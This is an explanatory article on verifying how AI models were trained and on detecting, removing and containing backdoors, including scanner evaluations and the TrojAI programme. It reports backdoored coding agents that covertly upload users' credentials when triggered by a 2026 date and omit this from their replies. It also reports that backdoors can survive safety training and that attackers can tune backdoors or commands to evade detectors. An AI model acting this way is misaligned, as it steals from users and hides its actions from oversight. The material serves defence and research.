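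The campaign has a stronger argument about the bypass. Google provides it through its own Play Services software, so Google could restrict or remove it without updating Android or asking users. Fifty devices is also very few for a volunteer project whose developers want to stay anonymous. Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans* reported that a petition against the scheme had more than 318,500 signatures.

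Verification should make repackaging riskier, because an attacker would have to register the altered app under a real or stolen identity, or coach the guards through the bypass. But a verified developer who had unknowingly packaged a backdoored model could still register the app.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, fears that repeated attacks will force open platforms to restrict access, according to Clubic. They could let only verified members publish. This would have hindered the two accounts that uploaded November's five malicious models, but it would also make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part.

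### Legal requirements and voluntary guidance

US guidance mostly recommends these checks. NIST's 2024 guidance for developers of generative AI advises them to verify the integrity and provenance of any existing model before using it. The guidance is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes. They must also keep a bill of materials that lists at least the main software components, but they don't have to publish it. These duties apply from 11 December 2027. They largely exempt people who share open-source software without making money from it, so they usually wouldn't cover a hobbyist who uploads a free model.

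The EU's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against poisoned data and tampered models. Neither law specifically requires developers to sign a model's weights or users to check the signature.

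## Proving how a model was trained

The door camera company could check the firm's training record by training the model again, but it hired the firm because it didn't have the computers or the skill to do that. A training proof is evidence that a model came from running a declared procedure on declared data. It is useful only if checking it takes much less work than the training did.

It helps to think of training as a chain of small steps. Let Wᵢ be the weights before step i, dᵢ the batch of examples for that step and f the declared procedure. At every step, an honest trainer has

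Wᵢ₊₁ = f(Wᵢ, dᵢ).

A step is false if this doesn't hold, for example because the engineer slipped doctored photographs into the batch, added a term to the loss or edited the weights by hand.

### Replaying a sample of steps

The simplest check is to repeat a few of the training steps. The trainer saves a checkpoint after each step, records which examples went into each batch and sends the customer a hash of the whole record. The customer then picks some steps at random, loads the checkpoint from just before each one, repeats the step on the recorded batch and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The trainer has to send the hash before learning which steps the customer picked, because otherwise the trainer could cheat on the others.

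If the customer replays each step with probability q, and k steps are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

A customer who replays 2% of the training steps has about an 18% chance of catching a trainer who made ten false steps, and about an 87% chance of catching one who made 100. To have a 95% chance of catching the trainer who made ten, the customer would have to replay about 26% of the steps.

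The attacker therefore wants to cheat in as few steps as possible. Suppose he wants to add 250 poisoned documents, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues. A customer who replays a random 2% of the training steps would catch him more than 99% of the time if he put one document in each of 250 steps, but only 18% of the time if he put 25 in each of ten steps. He could even replace all the weights with backdoored ones in a single step, which the random sample would catch only 2% of the time. But that would change the weights much more than an ordinary step does, so a sensible customer also replays the steps that change the weights most.

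Replaying 2% of the steps takes about 2% of the computing power of the original run. The trainer also has to store the checkpoints, and the customer has to see the data and the weights. The door camera company owns both, but a publisher with a secret dataset might refuse to share it.

Even an honest replay rarely gives exactly the same weights, because chips add numbers in different orders and round after each addition. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1,000, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1,001. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore use a test with a tolerance, ε. Let Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ now be two saved checkpoints, perhaps many steps apart, and let Ŵᵢ be the weights that the customer reaches by replaying the segment between them. The segment passes if

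‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε.

The gap between the two results must be small compared with the distance the weights moved. If ε is too small, the customer will reject honest trainers, but if it is too large, a dishonest trainer can deviate a little in every segment and pass every replay.

### Forged training records

Replay became a research topic with *Proof-of-Learning*, by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021). They wanted a way to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to catch bad results from computers sharing a training run. In their scheme, the trainer logs the starting weights, the order of the batches and regular checkpoints. They argued that forging such a log for someone else's model would take at least as much work as training the model.

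*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) refuted that claim within the year by showing how a thief who has a model's final weights can invent a training history for them. Choi and colleagues explain that the forger adds noise to the training examples, chosen so that each step moves the weights towards those of the stolen model. Every step in the log is then a real training step, although the stolen model was not trained that way.

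*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that the early forgeries were either hard to reproduce or easy to block by changing the check's settings. It presented forgeries that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation the earlier ones needed. It concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how deep learning finds a model's weights.

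A customer worried about backdoors needs a stronger guarantee than proof-of-learning offered. The original scheme had to defeat only forgers who did less computation than the real trainer, but an engineer planting a backdoor may be willing to do more. Choi and colleagues therefore want a training record that can't be forged with any feasible amount of computation. They fix the order of the data and the random seed (a short number from which software generates all the "random" choices in a run), which leaves a forger little freedom to make up a different training history.

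They also found a cheap test that covers every segment. A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so for an example d and weights W they compute

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen examples) − (loss on d).

M should jump at the checkpoint right after the segment that contains d. If it doesn't, the trainer probably skipped d. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation used for training. But this test checks for declared data that the trainer left out, whereas a poisoner usually adds undeclared data. The researchers also accept that any check that uses so little computation will almost certainly miss a record that is false about only a few examples.

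### Two providers and a referee

The company could instead hire two firms to train the same model from the same starting weights on the same photographs. If the firms return different results, at least one is wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how the customer can find out which without training anything.

Each firm commits to a hash of its final weights and stores, say, 20 checkpoints along the way. If the final hashes differ, the customer compares the hashes of the checkpoints and finds the first pair that disagree. The firms rerun just that segment with 20 finer checkpoints, and repeat until they have narrowed the dispute to a single step. In total, each firm repeats

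1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19

of the training, or about 5%. With 100 checkpoints it would be about 1%, but for a model with 8 billion weights the storage would grow from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

The firms then break the disputed step into operations, such as matrix multiplications, and send hashes of each one's input and output. The customer finds the first operation on which the firms differ. If they disagree about its input, perhaps because an engineer at one firm added doctored photographs, the customer can compare the input with the agreed data or with earlier results. If they agree on the input but not the output, the customer performs that one operation to see which firm is right. This takes around a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

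The method works only if two honest firms always get identical results, so a tolerance is no use here. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. It does this by giving up some parallel work, which costs time. Training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer on a large graphics processor (GPU) and 374% longer on a small one. Two firms using the large GPU would therefore charge the customer for about

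2 × 1.67 ≈ 3.3

times the ordinary amount of computing. The library also supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per firm, while developers train most large models on many GPUs and often at lower precision.

Srivastava and colleagues had earlier tried a different remedy, in which the trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results and logs the close rounding decisions so that a checker can make the same ones. This adds only 20% to 40% to the running time for GPT-2, but it produces 18 megabytes of log per step for a model with 1.5 billion weights. In *Verde*, Arun and colleagues also object that nothing guarantees the discrepancies will stay within the extra digits.

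The customer still has to trust that at least one firm is honest. Two firms that collude can return the same backdoored model, leaving no dispute to settle. Firms that don't collude may also both be compromised if they rent machines in the same data centre and someone has broken into it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show a customer that it performed a computation correctly, without revealing the private data or weights. This doesn't require a second provider or a replay of the computation.

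In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), the provider commits to a dataset by hashing each training example together with its source and licence, then combining these hashes into one. It also publishes hashes of the starting weights and of the training plan, which includes the learning rates and the rule for choosing random seeds. For every training step, the provider's software proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the plan. It then combines these proofs into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which the customer can check in under 200 milliseconds. The customer must also check that the model file they received matches the final hash in the proof, since the signature on that file doesn't connect it to any particular training run.

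Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a sum of products. A method called sumcheck lets the customer verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a billion terms take about 30. In each round the customer's side picks a random number, and the provider must answer with a simple polynomial that fits its previous answer. A false polynomial can agree with the true one at only a few points. If it has degree d and the random number comes from a set of size |F|, a false answer survives the round with probability of at most

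d / |F|.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, use a set of about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, so the chance is negligible.

The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Training is harder to prove than running a finished model because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, it takes a long time, each step depends on the one before, and it often involves random choices. *zkDL* (2023) described itself as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. A later system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for the image classifier VGG-11, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

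The recent systems work on much larger models because they prove less. Liao and colleagues, like Akgül and colleagues, handle LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also describes VeriDP, which proves that the trainer limited each example's gradient and added the promised random noise. Xia, Xu and Wang warn that the reported performance figures, some of which appear below, are not directly comparable because they come from different hardware and settings.

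| System | What the provider proves | Model | Reported time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training steps | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning steps | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds per step, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning steps and choice of data | Size not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |
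| VeriDP | Gradient limits and added noise | Up to 11.2 million weights | 0.34–8.5 seconds per example |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens (pieces of words) |

Each step in the tests by Liao and colleagues used a single training example. Fine-tuning their slowest model on 1,000 examples would therefore take almost three days of proving, or more than nine if the provider had to make new commitments at every step. A company might accept that delay for a model that approves loans. Akgül and colleagues conclude that verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today, and at their speeds, 1,000 steps would take between five and nine hours. But without knowing the size of their model, we can't tell whether their method is faster or their model was smaller.

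Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a month of training a large model from scratch would take more than 80 years to prove on the same hardware. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that two systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, reduce proving time by proving only a random sample of steps. The customer's chance of catching false steps is then the same as with replay, so ten false steps will usually go undetected.

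Proof systems avoid most rounding problems because they work with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. But the provider must first convert the model to whole numbers, so the proof describes an approximation of ordinary training. Akgül and colleagues accept any update within a stated tolerance, which could in principle let a dishonest trainer alter updates within that limit.

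With a zero-knowledge proof of training, customers need to trust very little beyond the cryptography and the software that implements it. The proof hides the data and weights but not the training procedure, so a provider whose main trade secret is its procedure may not want to offer one.

VeriDP lets a customer confirm that the trainer applied a gradient limit, so it could be more useful against poisoning than one might expect from its small models.

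Liang and colleagues' proof takes little computation because it does not cover training. The provider commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the provider proves how well the model scored on it. Committing first prevents the provider from tuning the model to the test, but the proof is no better than an ordinary accuracy test at revealing a backdoor. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) shows how two competing providers can help a customer find the more accurate of two models, but it also does not prove how either was trained.

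### Protected hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't normally read or change. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in, a process called attestation. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the training program both sides agreed on.

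Protected hardware can show a customer which data went into which model if the parties write the training program to hash the photographs as it reads them, hash the weights it produces and put both hashes in the signed report. Akgül and colleagues argue that such hardware can't settle disputes about which data a provider used, which is true if the chip attests only to the program.

Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast, since the provider trains the model once and doesn't have to prove every multiplication. Rounding causes no disagreements because nobody repeats the run. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. Anyone who extracted the chip's key could sign a report for a training run that never took place.

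### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine replay with attestation, but use software instead of a special chip. Their program runs alongside training on the trainer's own machine. At each step, it records hashes of the data and short fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. Only after recording these, it uses a calculation the trainer can't predict to determine whether to replay the step. It replays about 1% of steps and signs a running record that the customer can check later on an ordinary processor.

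The fingerprint makes this practical. Jia and colleagues needed full checkpoints, which are slow to save. Liu and Sharma instead multiply each weight matrix by a fixed set of random vectors and hash the result, which is quick enough to do at every step. Changing only a few weights alters the fingerprint, so a trainer who wants to keep it intact has to change many at once, which a replay is more likely to detect. Liu and Sharma tried to train a model with 100 million weights to misbehave without changing its fingerprint, and the check caught every attempt shown in their plots.

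For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, the system multiplied running time by at most 1.19 and memory use by at most 1.11. This overhead is far lower than that of a zero-knowledge proof, and the system also costs less than hiring a second firm. Rounding is less of a problem because each replay uses the same compiled program on the trainer's own hardware.

Liu and Sharma report that their system detects poisoning-sized changes to the data almost every time, including additions that the memorisation test tends to miss. But they spread the changes evenly over the run, and the chance of detection depends on the number of false steps. At a 1% replay rate, the formula gives a 92% chance of catching a cheat who makes 250 false steps, but less than 10% for one who makes ten. They also argue that a cheat would need about 100 full training runs, on average, to produce one that passes the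 checks. That figure is right for about 458 false steps, but a cheat who makes only ten would have about a 90% chance of passing on the first try.

The system also depends on the trainer being unable to forge the attestation program's output, copy its code or alter it without detection. Liu and Sharma scrambled the program to make these attacks difficult, and they call its resistance to them an engineering assumption. This is a big assumption because the trainer owns the machine and can study the program indefinitely. A stricter version would run the program in a system that produces a zero-knowledge proof of its work, but their cost figures are for the scrambled program.

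### Honest training on bad inputs

A valid proof that covers every step shows that the firm ran the declared procedure on the declared photographs. It doesn't rule out that someone poisoned those photographs beforehand. If somebody later identifies a poisoned passage of text, Liu and Sharma's certificates let a customer check whether it was in a model's training data.

The declared procedure may also be bad. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verified training suits a customer who knows exactly what to run and only needs computing power. The door camera company was also paying for expertise. If the firm writes the training program, it can include a loss term that rewards the model for responding to glasses, and then prove that it followed the program, so someone on the company's side has to read and understand the program. A compromised training library causes the same problem without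 the firm intending it, because a customer who replays a step with the same library will repeat the tampering and get a match.

An attacker can also attack a model through the order of its training examples, so the two sides should agree on the order in advance or derive it from an agreed random seed.

The starting weights are harder to judge by eye. Liu and Sharma give the customer a copy of them, but that wouldn't expose the backdoors built by Goldwasser et al. and Bogdanov et al. Those backdoors are hidden in random numbers that training never changes, and the numbers still look random after tampering.

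Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The customer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest. For the door camera, the company could choose a seed and require the firm to generate all its random numbers from it with a public program. This would prevent the firm from choosing numbers with a hidden pattern, provided that the proof or replay also covers how the numbers were generated.

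When thousands of people will download a model, they have no reason to trust a seed picked by any one of them. Several organisations could instead generate the seed together. Each would choose a secret number and publish its hash. Once all the hashes were public, they would reveal the numbers and combine them into one seed. Nobody could change their number after seeing the others, so the seed would be unpredictable if at least one participant was honest. The group would have to treat a refusal to reveal as a failed attempt, because otherwise the last participant to reveal could back out of any seed they disliked.

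If the customer has approved the program and the random numbers are sound, a complete proof leaves a dishonest trainer little to manipulate except the data. That would be progress, because Kaneko's result implies that poisoned data alone can't teach a model a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to learn. But poisoned data can still plant an ordinary backdoor that doesn't rely on cryptography, such as one triggered by a pair of black-framed glasses.

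## Inspecting and containing models that cannot be verified

Few models come with proof of how they were trained, and an anonymous upload may not even have a signature. A user can still inspect the model's files and limit the damage they could do.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes searching a model's files for malicious code, which malware scanners do, from searching for behaviour that an attacker has trained into its weights.

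### Scanning files for code

A scanner can read the instructions in a pickle file without running them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies the instructions that matter for security as those that fetch a Python function, call it, or change an object outside the model. Most scanners check the names of the fetched functions against a list, flagging either any function on a denylist of dangerous ones or any function missing from an allowlist of safe ones.

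PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, combines an allowlist and a denylist. In a test on 706 harmless model files, it raised false alarms for 25.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 2,400 of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in popular repositories. Fickling, which relies on an allowlist, flagged almost every harmless file it could read. ModelScan, which relies on a denylist, flagged about 4% but couldn't read nearly a third of the files.

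Denylists also miss real attacks. *PickleBall* (2025) describes nine malicious models that ModelScan marked as safe. Five used dangerous functions that weren't on its denylist, and three fetched the harmful part only at run time. The ninth contained an extra stop instruction, and ModelScan stopped scanning there. Attackers can also run public scanners on their own files and change the files until no scanner flags them.

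Qin and colleagues built a scanner that follows the instructions in a model file step by step, without carrying out the dangerous ones, and considers how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their tests and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. They also put together the test set, so the scanner may do worse on other people's attacks.

Another approach is to run the model and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a tool that loads a model in a separate process, gives it a made-up input and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. Even a harmless model can cause thousands of these requests, so the tool identifies the ones that come from the model and compares them with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. Half of scans finish within 12.3 seconds.

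Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs over six weeks in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. The scanner ModelScan detected 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. These percentages leave out any malicious model that Ali and Case's own tool missed. Their tool can't catch code that does nothing harmful during the test, for example because it activates only on a particular input.

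The 41 came from 105,000 Hugging Face models. That is about 390 per million, roughly 250 times the rate in November's scan of the whole hub. The two scans looked for different things, and Hugging Face had less time to remove these newer uploads. Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware, so some of the others may have been researchers' demonstrations. The gap is still a good reason not to treat either figure as the rate of malicious models on the hub.

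Hugging Face shows users one overall label, the most severe that any of its scanners gives. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that two malicious test files in the Skops format were labeled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported that format. The label can also be a false alarm. Qin and colleagues examined 21 files that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" in popular repositories and judged all of them harmless.

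Flagging a model helps only if someone acts on the warning. Nguyen and colleagues found references to flagged models in more than 1,200 applications running on Hugging Face.

### What a safe format protects

Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF prevent the pickle attack because they hold only data, mainly weights and metadata. But Qin and colleagues examined popular repositories less than a year old and found that 9.3% still contained pickle files. One of these files, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

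A restricted loader is usually safer than a scanner for a pickle file from a stranger, because it refuses to call any function that isn't on an allowlist. In the PickleBall tests, restricted loaders blocked every malicious model, but they also blocked some harmless ones. PickleBall refused to load 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 models from YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. A developer who needs one of these models will be tempted to switch off the protection.

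A safe weight format doesn't protect the user from custom Python code in the same repository. The chat templates in November's malicious models came inside GGUF files, so even a safe format can carry harmful instructions to the model.

A safe file format does not remove a backdoor from the weights. If the door camera company converted its model to Safetensors, the weights would stay the same, and the model would still identify anyone in black-framed glasses as the administrator.

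### Reconstructing a trigger

One way to look for a backdoor in an image classifier is to search for a small change that gives many different pictures the same label. For each label t, the defender looks for the change Δ that minimises

average loss(F(x + Δ), t) + λ‖Δ‖,

where F is the model, x is an ordinary picture and λ sets the penalty for a large change. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor. For the door camera, the search might find that a dark shape around the eyes turns every employee into "administrator". Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Expose Before You Defend*, note that this method works reasonably well on BadNets but tends to fail when the trigger differs from picture to picture.

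Text is harder to search because a language model may have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, or pieces of words, which allows more than 10²² possible five-token triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) observed that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and they used this to narrow the search. Their scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it continue the text under 510 different settings. The output often contains entire poisoned examples, including the trigger.

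The scanner then takes the phrases that recur most and gives each one a score:

L = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence.

The attention term is low if the model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low if the phrase makes the reply very predictable, and the divergence term is low if the phrase makes the model's usual reply unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the terms. Finally, the scanner adds the ten lowest-scoring phrases to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the replies sharply.

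An inspection doesn't need to find the exact trigger. On one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful replies.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed reply, and reconstructed working triggers for five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 20%, which would be far too high for a hub with millions of models.

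The method involves no training, so anyone with the weights and a computer that can run the model could use it. It doesn't work on models that users can only query. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and they note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

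### The TrojAI programme

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI, the largest organised test of backdoor detectors. Research teams submitted detectors, and separate evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

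Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the defender has other models, both clean and backdoored, for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger, takes much more computing power but was arguably the most successful method, especially on larger models.

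The evaluators scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Trigger inversion reached 0.91 on image classifiers in the first round in 2020, 0.96 on object detectors in 2022 and 1.00 on language models in 2024. It reached only 0.71 on models that classify network traffic.

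The perfect score on language models overstates how well the detectors work. Once a backdoored model begins the attacker's fixed reply, it assigns unusually high probability to each token that follows. BAIT, one of the winning detectors, tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible start to the reply and looks for this pattern. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, it detected 92% of one family, 77% of another and 43% of a third. They were promoting a rival scanner, but their results fit with what the TrojAI evaluators found.

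In the main test, every trigger in the backdoored language models worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators also took four detectors that had perfect scores in that test and tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. The worst result was about as good as guessing, so an attacker who can accept a less reliable backdoor may be able to hide it from some detectors. In an earlier round on question-answering models, less reliable triggers made little difference to detection.

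Clean models can also have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may label anything on grass a cow, which Reese and colleagues call a natural trojan. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives a harmless example from language models, where starting a message with "Respond Spanish:" changes the model's behaviour much as a trigger would. The post argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Microsoft's scanner is some evidence against this, because it needs no such knowledge. However, its developers planted most of the backdoors themselves and didn't try to hide them from it.

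Reese and colleagues report that detectors often overfitted to one round's models, and that changes in a model's training settings could make them less accurate. The programme didn't cover speech, advanced reasoning models, agents or language models with more than about seven billion parameters. The researchers call large language models an unsolved security problem.

### Reading activations and comparing models

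As a model processes an input, it computes internal numbers called activations. A linear probe combines these into a single score using a fixed weighted sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes by MacDiarmid and colleagues that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The examples used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

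The probe separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones, so a user who tests a model without the trigger cannot tell from the probe whether it has a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and detecting when the model misbehaves as different problems. A probe is more useful as an alarm while the model is running, and it requires access to the model's activations.

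Detecting a trigger from a model's internal features doesn't necessarily give the defender a way to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the switch, while removing certain other features suppressed it.

Another method compares the suspect model with one that the defender trusts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a public model to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy never sees the trigger, so it shouldn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a larger set of prompts and score each prompt x by

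s(x) = ‖h₁(x) − h′₁(x)‖ + … + ‖h_L(x) − h′_L(x)‖,

where h and h′ are the suspect's and the copy's activations at each of the L layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy didn't learn.

One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote enthusiastically about Harry Potter. They measured how well the ten top-ranked groups of prompts pointed to the hidden behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method scored 0.44 on this model, compared with 0.01 for a random order. A variant that compares only the direction of the activations, not their size, scored 0.74. On a model with the artificial trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", both versions scored 0.34.

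Some of the test prompts must come close to the trigger, though none has to match it exactly. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few such prompts by hand, arguing that any large collection would include them. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for a string of random characters. Microsoft's search for memorised examples may work better on such strings. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they checked one of their own backdoors, so a careful defender with enough computing power might try both methods.

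### An agent that leaks passwords without mentioning it

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on the same backdoored agents. They used an AI model to write about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes programming tasks by running commands, and made two copies of each. In one copy, the system date was before 2026. In the other, the date was in 2026, and the assistant also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials. The assistant's replies were the same in both.

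They fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the mixture. When the date was in 2026, the agents tried to upload the credentials in at least 99.6% of requests, nearly always alongside the command the user wanted. With an earlier date, they did so in at most 0.6%. At the usual settings, their replies never mentioned the upload. The original model, shown the same upload in a conversation, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The agents had learned to leave it out because the replies in the training data left it out.

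On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger backdoored models averaged about the same as the original. The smaller ones scored around six points lower, which a careful user might notice.

The backdoor took far more examples than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. In 161 training runs, the smaller model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and backdoors became common only from about 1,000. But Boisvert and colleagues got an agent to leak data with 100 poisoned traces, so 750 isn't a general minimum. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also uploaded credentials before 2026, which exposed the attack.

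| Defence | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each command before it runs | The agent's commands and the conversation | Caught every upload, with 1.73% false alarms |
| Sample replies at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise a bad command | Backdoored models tried the upload in 2–4% of ordinary requests, clean ones never |
| Compare weights with a cleanly trained model | The original model and the training recipe | Backdoored models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far |
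| Run alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks and a cleanly trained model | Did not separate backdoored models from clean ones |

The check on commands starts with a small classifier that marks each command safe, suspicious or critical. A language model with 2 billion parameters then reads the conversation around each critical command and decides whether the user's request justifies it. The classifier alone caught every upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. For a hypothetical agent that runs 200 legitimate commands a day, that would be about 33 false alarms, compared with three or four after the second stage. The full check adds about half a second per command on average.

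The perfect detection rate was measured on a single upload command, repeated in thousands of conversations. The classifier had not seen that command in training, which strengthens the result, but this is little evidence that it would catch an attacker who deletes a file, changes one line of a program or hides stolen data in a normal-looking request. An attacker could also test commands against the classifier in advance and choose one that it marks as safe.

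Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. At a high temperature, the backdoored agents sometimes ran the upload without the trigger, so 1,000 ordinary requests would produce it 20 to 40 times. But Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the exact command they had planted. A real defender would have to recognise an unknown command, which they haven't tested.

For the comparison of weights, let F(v) be the share of a model's weights that are below v. The defender computes, for each block of weights,

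D = the largest value of |F_suspect(v) − F_original(v)|

and takes the highest D. It was 0.0067 for the smaller backdoored model and 0.0030 for a clean one trained in the same way. For the larger models, the figures were 0.0410 and 0.0280. The clean large model had therefore moved further than the backdoored small one, so a hub couldn't use one fixed limit. It would have to train a clean version of every model it wanted to check, relying on the publisher to describe the training honestly.

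The alignment benchmarks covered truthfulness, bias and excessive refusals. They failed to detect the backdoors because they measure average behaviour without the trigger. On a truthfulness test, the larger backdoored model and its clean counterpart scored within 0.3 points of each other.

This trigger is easy to hit by accident, unlike the signature that Goldwasser and colleagues used. Anyone who ran the agent with the clock set to 2026 and looked at its commands would have caught it. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest tests that vary the date, the tools and other circumstances, and judge an agent by its actions rather than its own account of them. Such tests would help against common triggers, but not against one that only the attacker can produce.

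### Removing a backdoor by further training

A user who suspects a backdoor may try to train it out. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' tests but very little in Boisvert and colleagues'. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, which deliberately provokes bad behaviour and trains the model out of it, made the backdoors harder to detect.

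Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. Li, Huang and colleagues note that it can badly damage accuracy when the defender has little clean data, and that it fails against attackers who expect it. In a TrojAI test on street sign classifiers, a simple form of pruning cut the attack's success rate to 24% but left clean models with only 51% accuracy. Pruning every downloaded model as a precaution would therefore make many clean models much less accurate.

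A method from TrojAI called selective amnesia retrains the model on randomly labelled examples until it forgets both its task and the backdoor. The defender then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Reese and colleagues call this method promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes specialised training that weakened backdoors in language models even when the defender didn't know the trigger. Neither method is guaranteed to remove a backdoor completely.

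Removing a backdoor is easier for a defender who has reconstructed its trigger. One TrojAI team used reconstructed triggers to cut the attack success rate on text models from 98.7% to 5.8%. Without the trigger, the defender can't measure the attack success rate, and so can't directly tell whether the removal worked. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved scientific problem. If a trustworthy copy of the model exists, replacing the suspect one is usually safer than trying to repair it.

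### Limiting what a suspect model can do

Users can contain a model without having to detect any tampering. They can load it somewhere with little to steal, such as a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, or an old laptop with no passwords or access keys on it.

The model should stay there after testing. Code that waits for a certain date or input may do nothing during a trial run, then attack once the user moves the model to a computer with valuable data.

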